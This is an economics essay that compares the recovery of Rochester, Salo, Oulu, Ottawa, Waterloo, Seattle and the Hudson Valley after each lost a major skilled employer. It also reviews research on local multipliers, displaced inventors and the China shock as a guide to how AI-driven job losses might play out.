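Wiebe's *Moretti replication published in AER* lists ten problems, one of which affects the data behind the Rochester comparison. Moretti's cleaning code produces a slightly different sample each time it runs. None of the ten problems is about the comparison itself. The Rochester estimates are also less steady than the headline figure suggests. To check whether Kodak's suppliers were driving the result, Moretti left out inventors in technologies sold to makers of photographic equipment. The suppliers were not driving it, but the estimate in that check was 0.377 in his February 2021 draft and 0.459 in the August draft.

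If cluster size explains only part of the fall, Xerox's troubles over the same years are the obvious possible explanation for the rest. When Moretti excludes Xerox's inventors, he gets an estimate of 0.076, in line with his other cross-sectional estimates. He does not report the same check for the people he followed over time, the group that produced the puzzling estimate.

Corning is a less obvious but perhaps better candidate. It had 99 patents in 1996, the most of any remaining firm, while Bausch and Lomb had 42. Its optical fibre business crashed along with telecoms investment in 2001. Its headquarters are well to the south of Rochester, so its scientists probably had little daily contact with Kodak's. A drop in their output would count towards Moretti's estimate but have nothing to do with Kodak.

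The number of people involved is also small. Rochester had a little over 1% of the country's inventors outside Kodak, so perhaps a hundred of the 8,213 lived there in 1996. Taken at face value, the margin of error on the 19% runs from about 5% to 30%. The true margin must be wider, because only one city lost Kodak, and data on other cities cannot separate the effect of that loss from anything else that happened in Rochester between 1996 and 2007. Running the same comparison on each of the other 178 areas would help show how often a gap this large turns up by chance.

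Patents are also an imperfect measure of useful invention. Wiebe found that inventors in larger clusters get fewer citations per patent, reversing Moretti's result, and he suggests that some of their extra patents may have been filed mainly for use in lawsuits. A fall in patenting when a cluster shrinks may therefore overstate the loss of useful inventions.

Inventors near Kodak probably became less productive, by roughly 7% to 10%, and an unknown part of that decline came from having fewer colleagues in town. The 19% estimate is too fragile to apply to other cities.

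### Where Kodak's inventors went

Some of Kodak's researchers took their skills to other Rochester firms, but patent counts suggest that they didn't make up for the decline. If Kodak's 1,254 inventors were 51% of the area's total, about 1,200 others worked elsewhere in the area. By 2007 the total had roughly halved, to about 1,220, of whom 204 were at Kodak. Other employers then had about 1,010 inventors, some 190 fewer than before, even though Kodak's count had fallen by more than 1,000. Xerox probably accounts for part of the drop at other employers. These figures leave out former Kodak researchers who went into teaching, management or small firms that don't patent, and who may have done well.

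In *Economic Crises, the Mobility of Displaced Inventors, and Regional Resilience*, the economic geographer Melissa Haller (2022) studied this kind of departure across the country and in a case study of Rochester. She traced inventors from 110 US firms that had closed, gone bankrupt, merged or been bought, including Kodak, General Motors and Motorola. In some regions, as many as 70% of the inventors who left went on to patent for another employer, while in others as few as 20% ever patented again.

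The 20% figure overstates the harm, because most inventors patent rarely even when nothing goes wrong at work. In Moretti's full data, the average inventor appears in only 2.1 years. Some of Haller's inventors had also left by choice or were ready to retire. The differences between regions are therefore more informative than the 20% itself. Haller found that inventors were more likely to patent again in cities with many firms working in a wide range of technologies, including ones unrelated to their own. A high-skill company town has few such firms, almost by definition.

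More productive and better-connected inventors found new research jobs more easily and were more likely to move to another city for them. A company town therefore tends to lose the people its remaining firms would most like to hire, and to keep those who find it hardest to get a new research job. Cities in the Northeast and Midwest appear to have had the largest net losses.

Haller also measured how long inventors who left a declining firm took to patent for a new one, and how that gap affected the rest of their careers. A long gap matters more in fields where research moves quickly. Moretti cites industry studies in which the average project took less than a year in semiconductors and three to six months in information technology. An engineer in those fields who files nothing for four years has probably missed several projects, but a drug researcher with the same gap may have been working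 the whole time.

Start-ups are the main offset to these losses, and Haller argues from the Rochester case that a big firm's decline can open up new kinds of growth. But the Rochester Beacon counted only about 700 people, including receptionists and machinists, at firms founded by former Kodak staff, while Kodak lost more than 1,000 local inventors alone in a decade. The people best able to start a technology firm are also often the ones with good offers from Boston or California, so a city that wants more start-ups is competing for the small group most likely to leave.

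### The loss of local spending

The second way an employer supports its neighbours is through its staff's spending, which the local multiplier measures. The best-known estimates are also by Moretti, whose *Local Multipliers* (2010) covers US cities between 1980 and 2000. To keep local conditions from distorting the results, he predicted the growth of each city's exporting industries from its starting mix of industries and national trends, then looked at how many jobs appeared in local services. Each extra manufacturing job came with about 1.6 local service jobs, each skilled job with 2.5, and each unskilled job with 1. Skilled workers earn more and spend a good part of their income on local services. In his book *The New Geography of Jobs* (2012), he put the figure at five for high-tech jobs.

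Other economists get much smaller estimates. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre in Michigan, estimated in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States* that a new job in an exporting industry typically adds about 1.3 to 1.7 local jobs, including the new job itself, so only 0.3 to 0.7 are other jobs.

Suppose a metro area with 500,000 jobs, about the size of Rochester, loses 10,000 skilled jobs at a firm that sells to the rest of the country.

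| Multiplier used | Other local jobs lost | Total lost | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik and Sotherland, exporting industries (0.3 to 0.7) | 3,000 to 7,000 | 13,000 to 17,000 | 2.6% to 3.4% |
| Moretti, skilled jobs (2.5) | 25,000 | 35,000 | 7% |
| Moretti, high-tech jobs (5) | 50,000 | 60,000 | 12% |

The top row would be a bad recession and the bottom row a catastrophe. Which is closer depends a good deal on what the 10,000 people do next. The higher rows are calculated as if all of their salaries vanish from the area. If half of them find equally well-paid work at other local firms that sell outside the region, the 25,000 in the middle row drops to 12,500. Company pensions would also soften the loss.

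These estimates also come largely from cities that were adding jobs. A new engineering job often brings in a household that needs a house, a school place and a doctor, but the household doesn't leave as soon as the job is lost, so local services may shrink more slowly than they grew.

Rochester's record fits the low estimates better than the high ones. With a multiplier of 2.5, Kodak's cuts since 2000 would have eliminated about 80,000 jobs in the area, far more than the gap of about 14,000 that opened between Rochester and Buffalo. Many of Kodak's jobs were not skilled, which lowers the expected loss, and hospitals were hiring throughout, but those two factors would have to explain a difference of about 66,000 jobs.

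### House prices and the tax base

Shrinking cities lose people slowly partly because houses last a long time. Glaeser and Gyourko (2005), in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing*, pointed out that when demand to live in a city rises, new building holds prices down and the population grows. When demand falls, the existing houses remain, so prices fall a lot and the population falls only a little. Some people stay because housing is cheap, and others move in because they care more about low costs than high wages.

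Low house prices help displaced professionals who want to stay and buy, but hurt those who want to sell and leave. An engineer with a $200,000 house and a $160,000 mortgage has $40,000 to put toward a house in Boston, where houses cost far more. If prices fall by 10%, that becomes $20,000. In a company town, prices are most likely to fall in the same years as the layoffs, so people can lose their salary and much of their savings together. We can't tell from this how much Kodak contributed to Rochester's low house prices, since slow growth across Upstate New York would have held them down anyway.

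Falling property values also reduce a city's revenue. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, found that house prices and business activity fell in US areas facing rising Chinese competition, relative to other areas. Local governments rely heavily on property and sales taxes, so their revenue fell and they spent less on public services. State and federal money made up only part of the difference. Those areas were mostly factory towns. A city that loses highly paid staff such as engineers might lose more revenue per job, because they own more expensive houses and spend more in shops.

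The employer's own buildings can matter even more to property taxes than the houses. A city with $10 billion of taxable property that needs $200 million a year would set a tax rate of 2%, and the owner of a $200,000 house would pay $4,000. If the main employer closed and demolished a plant worth $1 billion, the city would have to raise the rate to 2.22% to collect the same $200 million, and the owner's bill would rise to $4,444. If all the remaining property then lost a tenth of its value, the rate would have to rise to 2.47%, and the owner would still pay $4,444, on a house worth $180,000.

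Many states cap the rate or the total. A city that reaches the cap has to cut services instead, often schools and street repairs, which gives the families with the most choice about where to live another reason to pick a suburb or another state.

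## Did other cities that lost a skilled employer fare the same way?

Rochester stagnated after Kodak's decline, but some other cities that lost a skilled employer did much better, and others did much worse. Boeing, IBM, Nortel, Nokia and BlackBerry each cut more than half of their staff in places that had relied on them. Seattle later boomed, while the Finnish town of Salo lost more than a quarter of its jobs.

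Academic studies cover the Finnish and Canadian cities in some detail, but the evidence on Boeing and IBM comes mostly from head counts reported in the press. Nearly all the figures are for jobs rather than local pay. The comparison omits Endicott, IBM's birthplace near Binghamton, because reliable figures on the job cuts there are lacking.

### Oulu and Salo after Nokia

Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones until Apple's iPhone and Google's Android overtook it. Its Finnish workforce fell from 23,015 at the end of 2007 to about 5,000 by 2013. Roughly half were highly skilled, and the rest mostly assembled phones. In *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse*, Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues (2024) used national records to follow these workers. Three years after the layoffs, former Nokia workers were about five percentage points more likely to be unemployed than similar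 people laid off by other firms in the same areas at the same time. Their incomes had also fallen further, and the less skilled lost the most.

Salo is a town of a little over 50,000 people in south-west Finland whose main industry was making phones. *Place Leadership as a Mobilisation of Assets* (Sotarauta, Sopanen and colleagues, 2022) reports that high-tech manufacturing provided a quarter of the town's jobs in 2005. Nokia's subcontractors began closing or moving away in about 2006, as the company looked for cheaper suppliers abroad. Nokia stopped making phones in Salo in 2012. Microsoft bought the phone business in 2014 and closed the town's remaining development unit the next year. Jobs in information and communications technology in the Salo area fell from 4,617 in 2010 to 1,253 in 2015 and 1,037 in 2020.

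Kurikka (2025), in *Regional resilience*, compared the average number of jobs of all kinds in each Finnish sub-region (a town and its surrounding municipalities) in 2005–07 and 2015–17. Salo lost 27.6% of its jobs, the worst result in the country. Oulu, a northern city where Nokia had both research and manufacturing, gained 6.9%, the second-best result. Salo's population grew throughout Nokia's boom but has fallen since 2010.

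Salo's total job loss also gives a rough check on the local multiplier. Electronics employment there fell by about five-sixths, from 6,400 in 2000 to around 1,000 in 2020. If all high-tech manufacturing shrank as much, the direct loss was about 21% of all local jobs. The remaining 7 points or so would be other jobs, about one for every three lost in high-tech manufacturing. That is at the low end of US estimates, and even that ratio may be too high, since the 2009 recession hit Salo at the same time.

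Oulu's technology sector recovered less fully than its job total suggests. Sotarauta and colleagues counted 10,002 ICT jobs there in 2010, 8,332 in 2015 and 11,267 in 2020. The total rose 13% over the decade, compared with 20% for Finland as a whole. The cuts had also begun before 2010. *The Benefits of an Apathetic Anchor* (Ornston and Camargo, 2021) cites research that found Oulu's technology employment was about 20% below its 2001 peak. VentureBeat's report that tech employment there was higher than ever therefore looks too optimistic.

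Some of the difference between the two places arose because Nokia sold its phone business, in which Salo had specialised, but kept its mobile network business. In September 2025 it opened a research and manufacturing campus in Oulu for 5G and 6G equipment (Nokia, 2025). Oulu's ICT sector is still growing, though the Regional Council of Northern Ostrobothnia's *ICT and tourism are driving the business cycle in Northern Ostrobothnia* (2026) reports that employment in the region lags behind sales.

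Oulu also has a university, while Salo has only a vocational college. The nearest university of applied sciences ended its information technology course in Salo in the early 2010s, just as people needed retraining. Kurikka compares Salo with Tampere, another Nokia city, which recovered. Laid-off engineers in Tampere had more firms to join and wanted to stay there, while many in Salo left. Tampere's public bodies and firms were also used to working together, whereas Salo's town government had mainly run basic services and had to learn how to support business.

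It is hard to say how much the universities helped, because before the crisis Nokia had built up its research where it could find skilled people and university partners, as Sotarauta and colleagues describe. A university may help a city recover, or it may attract the kind of jobs that are easier to replace.

### Ottawa and Waterloo after Nortel and BlackBerry

Nortel made telephone exchanges and fibre-optic equipment, and Ottawa was its main research centre. At its height in 2001 it had 16,000 employees there, 12,000 of them in research and development, according to Microwave Journal. Ornston and Camargo put the peak at about 15,000 and report that the company had cut two-thirds of those jobs by 2002. In Waterloo, Ontario, BlackBerry, then called Research in Motion, made the first commercially successful smartphone. It employed about 10,000 people there in 2011 and roughly 2,700 by 2016.

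BlackBerry had 40% of the technology jobs in the Waterloo region, while Nortel had at most a fifth of those in Ottawa. Ottawa's metro area had about a million people and Waterloo's region about 500,000. If half the residents of each area worked, Nortel had about 3% of all local jobs and BlackBerry about 4%.

Waterloo nevertheless did better than Ottawa. Ornston and Camargo's census figures show that employment in Ottawa's technology firms fell by 19% between 2001 and 2006, from 72,835 to 58,880, and was still only 56,335 in 2016. Waterloo's fell by less than 3% between 2011 and 2016, from 24,490 to 23,810. BlackBerry had cut about 7,300 jobs, so other technology firms must have added about 6,600, or about nine for every ten it cut.

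Ottawa lost a second large employer at the same time. JDS Uniphase, which supplied Nortel with optical parts, cut its Ottawa workforce from 10,000 at its peak to 580 by 2003. Together the two firms shed about 19,000 jobs, while the whole sector shrank by 14,000, so other firms replaced little more than a quarter of the lost jobs. Some of the 19,000 had probably gone before the 2001 census, in which case other firms replaced even fewer.

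Ornston and Camargo, who drew on 55 interviews in Ottawa, Waterloo and Toronto, attribute the contrast to how closely each company was tied to the local technology industry. Nortel bought local firms, worked with its former staff and helped to fund the city's technology association. A local entrepreneur traced 450 companies back to Nortel. These ties helped Ottawa grow, but they also meant that most of the city's big technology firms sold telecoms equipment. When that market crashed in 2001, the firms that might have hired Nortel's engineers were laying off their own. The association had focused on research for large companies and had little to offer small software firms.

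BlackBerry had few ties to other local firms. None of its five largest suppliers was Canadian, and it sued a local start-up founded by a former student employee. Waterloo's other technology firms had little to do with phones as a result, so OpenText, a business software company with 4,000 employees, and Desire2Learn, an education software company with 1,000, could hire when BlackBerry shrank. At the height of the crisis, firms in the local technology association had 2,000 vacancies. The association also spent 30% of its budget on start-ups, and the number it supported rose from 8 in 2004 to 513 in 2014. University of Waterloo students founded many of these start-ups, but former BlackBerry staff founded few.

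This explanation contradicts the usual advice to cities, which is to tie a big employer closely to local firms. It fits the patent evidence that big firms in company towns exchange few ideas with their neighbours, but Rochester did not fare as well as Waterloo even though its big firms kept a similar distance. Ornston and Camargo cite earlier research that found Rochester's large companies used their power to exploit smaller ones. Distance seems to help only if other firms can grow before the big employer declines.

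Timing accounts for part of the gap between Ottawa and Waterloo. Nortel collapsed during a worldwide telecoms crash, while BlackBerry collapsed during a boom. Technology employment in Toronto fell by 2.2% between 2001 and 2006 and rose by 7.2% between 2011 and 2016. Relative to Toronto, Ottawa lost 17 percentage points and Waterloo lost 10. Waterloo still did better, but by far less than in the raw figures. Toronto is a poor control, however, if BlackBerry's staff moved there.

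The size of the loss also depends on how it is measured. Ornston and Camargo's main count of technology firms includes drug makers, aircraft makers and engineering consultancies. In ICT alone, Waterloo's employment fell by 18% between 2011 and 2016, and Ottawa's fell by 30% between 2001 and 2016. But when they counted people by occupation, regardless of employer, technical jobs in Waterloo rose by 11%. Technical jobs in Ottawa fell by 9% between 2001 and 2006 and were 6% below their 2001 level in 2016, a much smaller loss than in ICT. Some of Ottawa's engineers presumably found technical work with other employers, perhaps the federal government or its contractors.

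Most of the technical staff who left BlackBerry seem to have stayed nearby. Vinodrai and Spigel (2019) used online career profiles to trace 759 people who had worked for the company in Waterloo and left after 2008, and found 55.2% of them working in the region. People who keep such profiles up to date may be more employable than those who don't, and the sample leaves out managers and sales staff.

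The 2016 census is too early to judge Waterloo's long-term recovery. A smaller official survey put its ICT employment at 20,000 in April 2020, above its January 2011 level. Ottawa's was 48,000, still 34% below its May 2000 peak. By 2020, Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had replaced Nortel as Ottawa's leading company. That took more than ten years, and Shopify's founders did not come from Nortel.

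### Seattle after Boeing, and the Hudson Valley after IBM

Of the five companies, Boeing cut the most local jobs and cut them fastest. When the cuts began in 1969, the company had about one in six jobs in the two counties around Seattle, according to Post Alley's *It Won’t Be Your Grandfather’s Boeing Bust* (2020). The cuts removed about 60,000 jobs, or 10% of the two counties' total. Kodak took thirty years to cut 13%. Airlines had stopped ordering planes, and in March 1971 Congress ended funding for a supersonic airliner that Boeing was designing. Boeing's companywide employment fell by 42% during 1970 alone, based on the start-of-year figures in the University of Washington's *Document 48*.

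Unemployment in Seattle reached almost 14% in 1971, more than twice the national rate. The city's population fell from 565,000 in 1965 to below 500,000, according to the Association of Washington Cities (2023), though some of those people probably moved to the suburbs. Many of the laid-off engineers and machinists stayed, according to MyNorthwest, and house sales held up better than the national press suggested.

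Post Alley uses a multiplier of 3.9, meaning each Boeing job supports nearly three others in the area. If that had been true in 1969, the area would have lost about 234,000 jobs to the cuts, more than a third of its total. All of Washington State lost just over 80,000, some of them in timber and aluminium, which had their own slumps. Seattle's record is further evidence for a low multiplier, at least over a few years.

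By 2001 the two counties had more than twice as many jobs as in 1969. The early recovery involved little reinvention. Airlines began ordering planes again, and Boeing's total workforce rose from 62,400 at the start of 1971 to 102,042 at the start of 1979. The rest of the state's economy had picked up even sooner, helped by record wheat sales and a housing boom. In KUOW's *What can Seattle's 1970s 'Boeing Bust' teach us about recent tech layoffs?*, the historian Andrew Hedden said that business leaders later took credit for a recovery that owed more to federal money secured by the state's two powerful senators. Kodak and Nokia's phone business had no comparable upturn, because their customers had permanently switched to other products.

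IBM's cuts in the Hudson Valley, north of New York City, were slower and mostly permanent. Poughkeepsie and Kingston were the company's main centre for manufacturing computers, according to The American Prospect. Before the cuts, unemployment in the area was below 3%, according to an April 1993 magazine story republished by Tech Insider. IBM had more than 31,000 workers there in the mid-1980s and 9,800 in 1996, according to a local newspaper report reproduced in MacSurfer's *IBM local job numbers fall to new low*. The number then stayed fairly stable for a decade before it began to fall again.

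The New York Fed reports that manufacturing employment in Dutchess County, which includes Poughkeepsie, has fallen by about 75% since 1990, while jobs in health and education have nearly doubled. Rochester's economy shifted in the same way, though its factories lost a smaller share of their jobs. In the wider Poughkeepsie metro area, hotels, restaurants, transport and warehousing have grown fastest recently, according to a New York Fed profile. These industries usually pay much less than mainframe manufacturing. The metro area has about 700,000 people and has grown faster in Orange County, away from IBM's main plants.

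### What separated recovery from decline

The table compares the cases. The row for Salo covers the whole electronics industry because Nokia's local head count is hard to separate from its subcontractors'.

| Place and employer | Fall in local jobs at the employer | Main years of loss | Weight in the local economy at the peak | Main kind of work | Local employment later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
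| Seattle, Boeing | about 60,000 | 1969–71 | one in six jobs | production and engineering | more than doubled by 2001 |
| Hudson Valley, IBM | 31,000 to 9,800 | mid-1980s to 1996 | no reliable figure | mainly production | Dutchess factory jobs down about 75% since 1990 |
| Ottawa, Nortel | 15,000 to about 5,000 | 2000–02 | a fifth of technology jobs, about 3% of all jobs | three-quarters research | technology jobs down 23% after 15 years |
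| Oulu, Nokia | no reliable figure | 2009–14 | a third of technology jobs | research and production | all jobs up 7% after 10 years |
| Salo, Nokia | 6,400 to about 1,000 | 2008–15 | about a quarter of all jobs | mainly production | all jobs down 28% after 10 years |
| Waterloo, BlackBerry | 10,000 to 2,700 | 2011–16 | 40% of technology jobs, about 4% of all jobs | research and head office | technology jobs down 3% after 5 years |

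The best predictor of how a city fared is whether other employers wanted the same skills at the time of the layoffs. Software firms in Waterloo and Tampere did. Seattle had no other large aircraft maker, and many of its engineers had to wait for Boeing to hire again. Ottawa had more technology firms than Waterloo, but most of them sold to the same collapsing market as Nortel. The number of other employers therefore matters less than whether they do well or badly at the same time as the main one.

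Research jobs seem to have been easier to keep than production jobs. Foreign rivals' share of Ottawa's telecoms jobs rose from 10% in 2000 to 30% by 2005, and several rivals bought parts of Nortel after its bankruptcy and kept or expanded the staff. A rival that wants a laboratory's knowledge usually has to hire the people who have it, and they may refuse to move, whereas it can assemble phones wherever labour is cheap. Salo and Dutchess County, which lost mostly production work, did not get it back, and Seattle got its jobs back only because Boeing itself recovered. But research jobs offer only limited protection. Three-quarters of Nortel's staff in Ottawa did research, and the city's technology firms still employed far fewer people fifteen years later.

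Every place that recovered had a research university, but Ottawa and Rochester had them too, so a university is not enough for recovery. In Waterloo, the university helped mainly by producing graduates who started companies. It had opened its business incubators and entrepreneurship courses between 2002 and 2008, while BlackBerry was still growing.

Size mattered for the smallest towns. A town like Salo, where one industry provides a quarter of the jobs, cannot have many alternatives for people who lose them. Among larger cities, the bigger ones did not always recover faster, since Ottawa was about twice the size of Waterloo and recovered more slowly.

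The speed of the job losses does not predict how the cities fared. Boeing cut fastest and Seattle did best, while IBM and Kodak cut slowly and their areas stagnated or lost their best industry. This is probably because the causes differed. Aircraft orders can collapse in a year and recover just as quickly, while a new technology replaces an old one more slowly and the lost demand doesn't return. A slow decline may still be easier on the people involved, as it probably was in Rochester.

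A comparison of six places cannot separate five possible causes. Salo was small, had no university, did mostly production work and had few other employers, and any one of these could be enough to explain its outcome.

### Luck and famous cases

Seattle's later success also depended on chance. Microsoft moved there from Albuquerque in 1979, when it was a tiny company, largely because its founders, Bill Gates and Paul Allen, had grown up in the area. It arrived too late to end the Boeing slump, but it helped build the software industry that later made the city rich. Moretti estimates that Microsoft's presence makes Seattle's other computer scientists about 8% more productive. This benefit is less certain than the jobs that Microsoft and its imitators created, because the figure depends on his general estimate of the effect of cluster size, which Wiebe's re-examination put in doubt.

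Researchers and reporters also choose cities to study because the employer was famous or the recovery was striking, and few people write about a city where a mid-sized laboratory closed and little happened. Outcomes vary just as widely among less famous cases. Ornston and Camargo mention Jena in Germany, where IT employment grew while its main software company shrank. In Galway, Ireland, the closure of the computer maker Digital Equipment was very disruptive, but the industry eventually recovered. The high-tech cluster in Aalborg, Denmark, went into long-term decline.

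*Coping with Adversity* (Wolman, Wial and colleagues, 2017) covers all 361 US metro areas between 1978 and 2007, so it is a better guide to what usually happens than individual cases are. It recorded a shock when the national economy slowed sharply, or when one of an area's main exporting industries lost jobs equal to more than 0.75% of the area's total in a year. It counted a downturn if the area's growth rate then fell well below its average for the previous eight years, and a recovery if the old rate returned within four years. Of the nearly 1,500 shocks, 47% were not followed by a downturn, and areas recovered from 65% of the downturns that did occur.

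The shocks most like the loss of one employer were those that hit an industry in one area but not in the rest of the country. *Economic Shocks and Regional Economic Resilience* (Hill, St. Clair and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the study, counted 581 of these that did not coincide with a national slowdown. There was no downturn after 374 of them. Of the other 207, the area recovered in time after 160 and did not after 47, or 8% of the total. On this evidence, Rochester and Salo are exceptions, and most cities that lose part of an important industry are growing at their old rate again within a few years.

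The 8% is too reassuring for a high-skill company town. First, most of the shocks were much smaller than the famous ones. A metro area of 500,000 jobs needed to lose only 3,750 to be counted, while Boeing's cuts were equal to 10% of local jobs. Second, an area counts as recovered once it returns to its old growth rate. If it loses 10% of its jobs and then grows at 1% a year, as it did before, it has recovered by this definition, but it will always have about 10% fewer jobs than it would have had without the loss. Areas that lost jobs after a downturn took 5.6 years on average to get back to their earlier total. Hartford, Connecticut, a centre for insurance and jet engines, was still below its 1988 total twenty years later.

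The third reason is that the method barely detects slow declines. Outside the mid-1980s, Kodak's cuts in a typical year were too small to count as a shock on their own. Wolman and colleagues looked separately for long slumps, defined as seven years in a row in which an area's average growth lagged far behind the country's. They found 108, of which only 31 began within five years of a shock from which the area had failed to recover. So most of the long slumps had some other cause or built up too gradually for the method to identify a starting point.

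## Do educated workers and cities recover better from job loss?

A city's job count can recover even if the people who lost their jobs never do. So the record of Seattle or Salo doesn't show what usually happens to a laid-off engineer, or to the receptionist at the same firm. EIG argues that educated people and educated places both recover well, and its forecast that AI will do less harm than the China shock depends on both claims.

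EIG compared the 5% of workers most exposed to Chinese imports with workers in occupations where AI could do at least half of the tasks. Most of the first group had no education beyond high school, and 6% had an advanced degree. Most of the second group have a bachelor's degree, and 18% have an advanced degree. About 43% of the second group are in the best-paid third of earners, compared with about a third of the first. As evidence that workers like those in the second group cope better, EIG cites unemployment rates, earnings after the China shock, the Great Recession, the decline of coal and the growth of educated cities.

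Unemployment rates are the weakest part of this evidence. For more than eighty years, the least educated third of US workers has had a higher unemployment rate than the most educated third, usually at least twice as high. But an engineer who replaces a $120,000 job with a $70,000 one counts as employed, so unemployment rates don't measure the lost income.

### High earners after the China shock

*Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) uses Social Security records from 1992 to 2007 to follow the earnings of about 508,000 people with steady jobs. It measures how much Chinese imports grew in the industry where each person started. Imports might gain ground in an American industry because it was already failing for other reasons, so the study counts only the import growth that could be predicted from China's exports to eight other rich countries.

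They then compared two manufacturing workers, one at the 75th percentile of exposure (a quarter of manufacturing workers faced faster import growth) and one at the 25th. Over the 16 years, the more exposed worker's total earnings were lower by 46% of one year's starting pay. The loss varied greatly with pay before the shock. The table gives the gap between the two workers in years of starting pay, calculated from the published estimates and their 6.7-percentage-point difference in exposure.

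| Earlier pay, among people of the same age | At the original employer | At other manufacturers | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.59 | +0.06 | −0.69 | −1.22 |
| Middle third | −0.57 | +0.18 | −0.28 | −0.67 |
| Highest third | −0.61 | +0.15 | +0.45 | −0.01 |

EIG reports that the lowest-paid third of workers lost about 1.2 years of pay and the best-paid third almost nothing. Middle earners lost about eight months' pay, which is more than half of what low earners lost, although EIG calls it "much less." The estimate for the top third is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of about three and a half months' pay to a gain of about three months'.

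The first column is the most relevant to AI. High earners lost as much at their original employer as everyone else did. They made up the loss by finding good jobs elsewhere, and about three-quarters of what they regained came from outside manufacturing, where Chinese imports did not compete. An accountant who loses a bank job to AI may find that hospitals and insurers have bought the same software. If so, finding a good job elsewhere would be much harder than it was for high earners in the 2000s.

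The records do not include schooling, so the three groups differ in pay, which overlaps a good deal with education but is not the same. A well-paid toolmaker without a degree counts in the top third, and a poorly paid graduate in the bottom third. Tenure also made a big difference, though a smaller one than pay. People who had been with their employer for less than five years lost about a year's pay, while those with longer service lost about six weeks' pay. Younger workers lost only slightly more than older ones.

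Evidence from the Great Recession is similar. Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, found that each additional percentage point that local unemployment rose in 2007–09 lowered the working-age employment rate in 2015 by over 0.3 points. The effect was larger for low earners and older people, but that does not mean high earners were unaffected. It also appeared among people who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs.

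### Places recovered, but largely through other people

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the people and places hit by Chinese imports recovered together. It uses census and payroll records for 2000 to 2019 to count the jobs in each commuting zone and to follow the individuals who worked there at the start of that period. It reports the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to these imports, roughly the difference between an average area and one more exposed than 80% to 90% of areas.

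By 2019 such an area had lost 1.4 extra manufacturing jobs for every 100 working-age residents it had in 2000, but it had gained 3.5 extra jobs in other industries, a net gain of 2.1. The recovery was slow, and in 2010 the area was still slightly behind.

Yet the share of working-age people with a job fell by about one point, though that estimate is imprecise. The share could fall while the number of jobs rose because the population also grew. Suppose 60 of every 100 working-age adults had a job at the start. With 2.1 more jobs and 5% more adults (the main estimate of population growth), about 62 of 105 would have one, or 59%.

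Factory workers in the hit areas became less likely to move away. Among people who worked in manufacturing in 2000, the share working in a different commuting zone by 2019 was 1.6 percentage points lower in the more exposed area. The share still in local manufacturing was 1.2 points lower, and the share in other local work was 2.5 points higher. Autor and his co-authors suggest that falling house prices may have encouraged people to stay. As these workers aged, their Social Security and Medicare benefits brought in money that paid for local health care, which employed other people.

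The original workers' employment rate was almost one percentage point lower than that of comparable workers in 2010 but had mostly caught up by 2019. Some of this catch-up may be because the calculation drops people once they pass 64. Their pay and prospects did not catch up. They were less likely to rise into well-paid jobs and more likely to drop out of them, and those who left well-paying factories often ended up in industries that pay less for the same skills.

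The extra jobs went mainly to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. Many of the jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics. About 1.9 of the 2.1 extra jobs per 100 residents went to people with college degrees, but most of these graduates had not been there when the factories closed.

High earners in manufacturing again did better than their colleagues, though Autor and colleagues call their losses "not negligible". Their employment rate fell in the first decade. The net loss was entirely in high-paid jobs, with no matching rise in middle- or low-paid ones, so on balance those who lost good jobs stopped working rather than moving to lower-paid work. By 2019 their employment rate had recovered nearly all of the loss, through well-paid jobs. That is a good outcome, but it took nineteen years, and a manager who was 50 in 2000 would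 have been past retirement age by then.

*Trade Adjustment* found better outcomes for the best-paid third, partly because it measured exposure through a person's own industry up to 2007, while the later estimates measure exposure through the local area up to 2019. In the earlier data, a worker in a heavily exposed area lost an extra 20% of a year's pay between 1994 and 2007 compared with someone in a lightly exposed area, about half the loss from being in a heavily exposed industry. Workers therefore lost pay because of where they lived as well as the industry they worked in, which matters for anyone in a company town.

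Europe had a similar experience. Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues, in a chapter of the *OECD Employment Outlook 2026*, analysed payroll records from 14 rich countries. Their trade estimates pool nine Western European countries, where imports from Central and Eastern Europe mattered as well as imports from China. Areas with one standard deviation more trade exposure lost roughly a tenth of their manufacturing jobs in Western Europe and a seventh in the United States. Growth elsewhere in the local economy had made up the losses by 2013 in the United States and by 2015 in Western Europe. It made them up from the start in Germany, but never did in Canada.

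Most of this change came from older workers leaving employment and younger ones starting in other industries, rather than from factory workers changing industry or region. Net moves from manufacturing to other sectors explain 12% of the decline in manufacturing jobs in Western Europe and 14% in the United States. Net moves between regions explain 13% and 15%. The chapter's summary describes moves between regions as usually the less important of the two, but in these figures they account for slightly more of the decline. The American figures come from *Places versus people*, so they are not independent evidence.

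Areas hit by job losses recovered because young people took different jobs from their parents, which is worrying because early signs suggest that generative AI affects young people first. Barreto and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others (2025), who found that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had declined relative to less exposed ones. If professional firms stop hiring beginners, an area could lose the young workers who made earlier recoveries possible.

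### Do educated places recover better?

The evidence for EIG's claim about cities is weaker than the evidence for its separate claim about people. In *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an interview on The New Bazaar podcast, EIG's chief economist Adam Ozimek named Raleigh, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, as cities that were among the most exposed to Chinese imports and "did just fine". Both have many graduates, but San Jose also has hundreds of technology firms that could hire people from a failing one, and Raleigh was growing fast for several reasons. Neither city depended on one employer, so their success could be due to the number of firms, the graduates or both.

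The OECD chapter also draws on a study of places under industrial pressure in six countries between 1975 and 2023. More than half of them held up or recovered within a decade. Those with universities, a broad service sector and a younger population did better. These features usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. Ottawa had universities and many graduates, but its technology industry had not recovered after fifteen years.

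Evidence from recent digital technology is more favorable to EIG. Barreto and colleagues scored regions by how many digital patents related to their industries between 2012 and 2021. By 2017 the more exposed regions, where graduates tend to live, had gained about 0.4 extra jobs per 100 working-age residents in Europe and the United States, and 2.0 in Canada. Routine manual jobs declined. The study is a fair test of how educated regions handle technology that mostly helps educated workers, as software did in those years, but it can't show what happens when technology does those workers' jobs.

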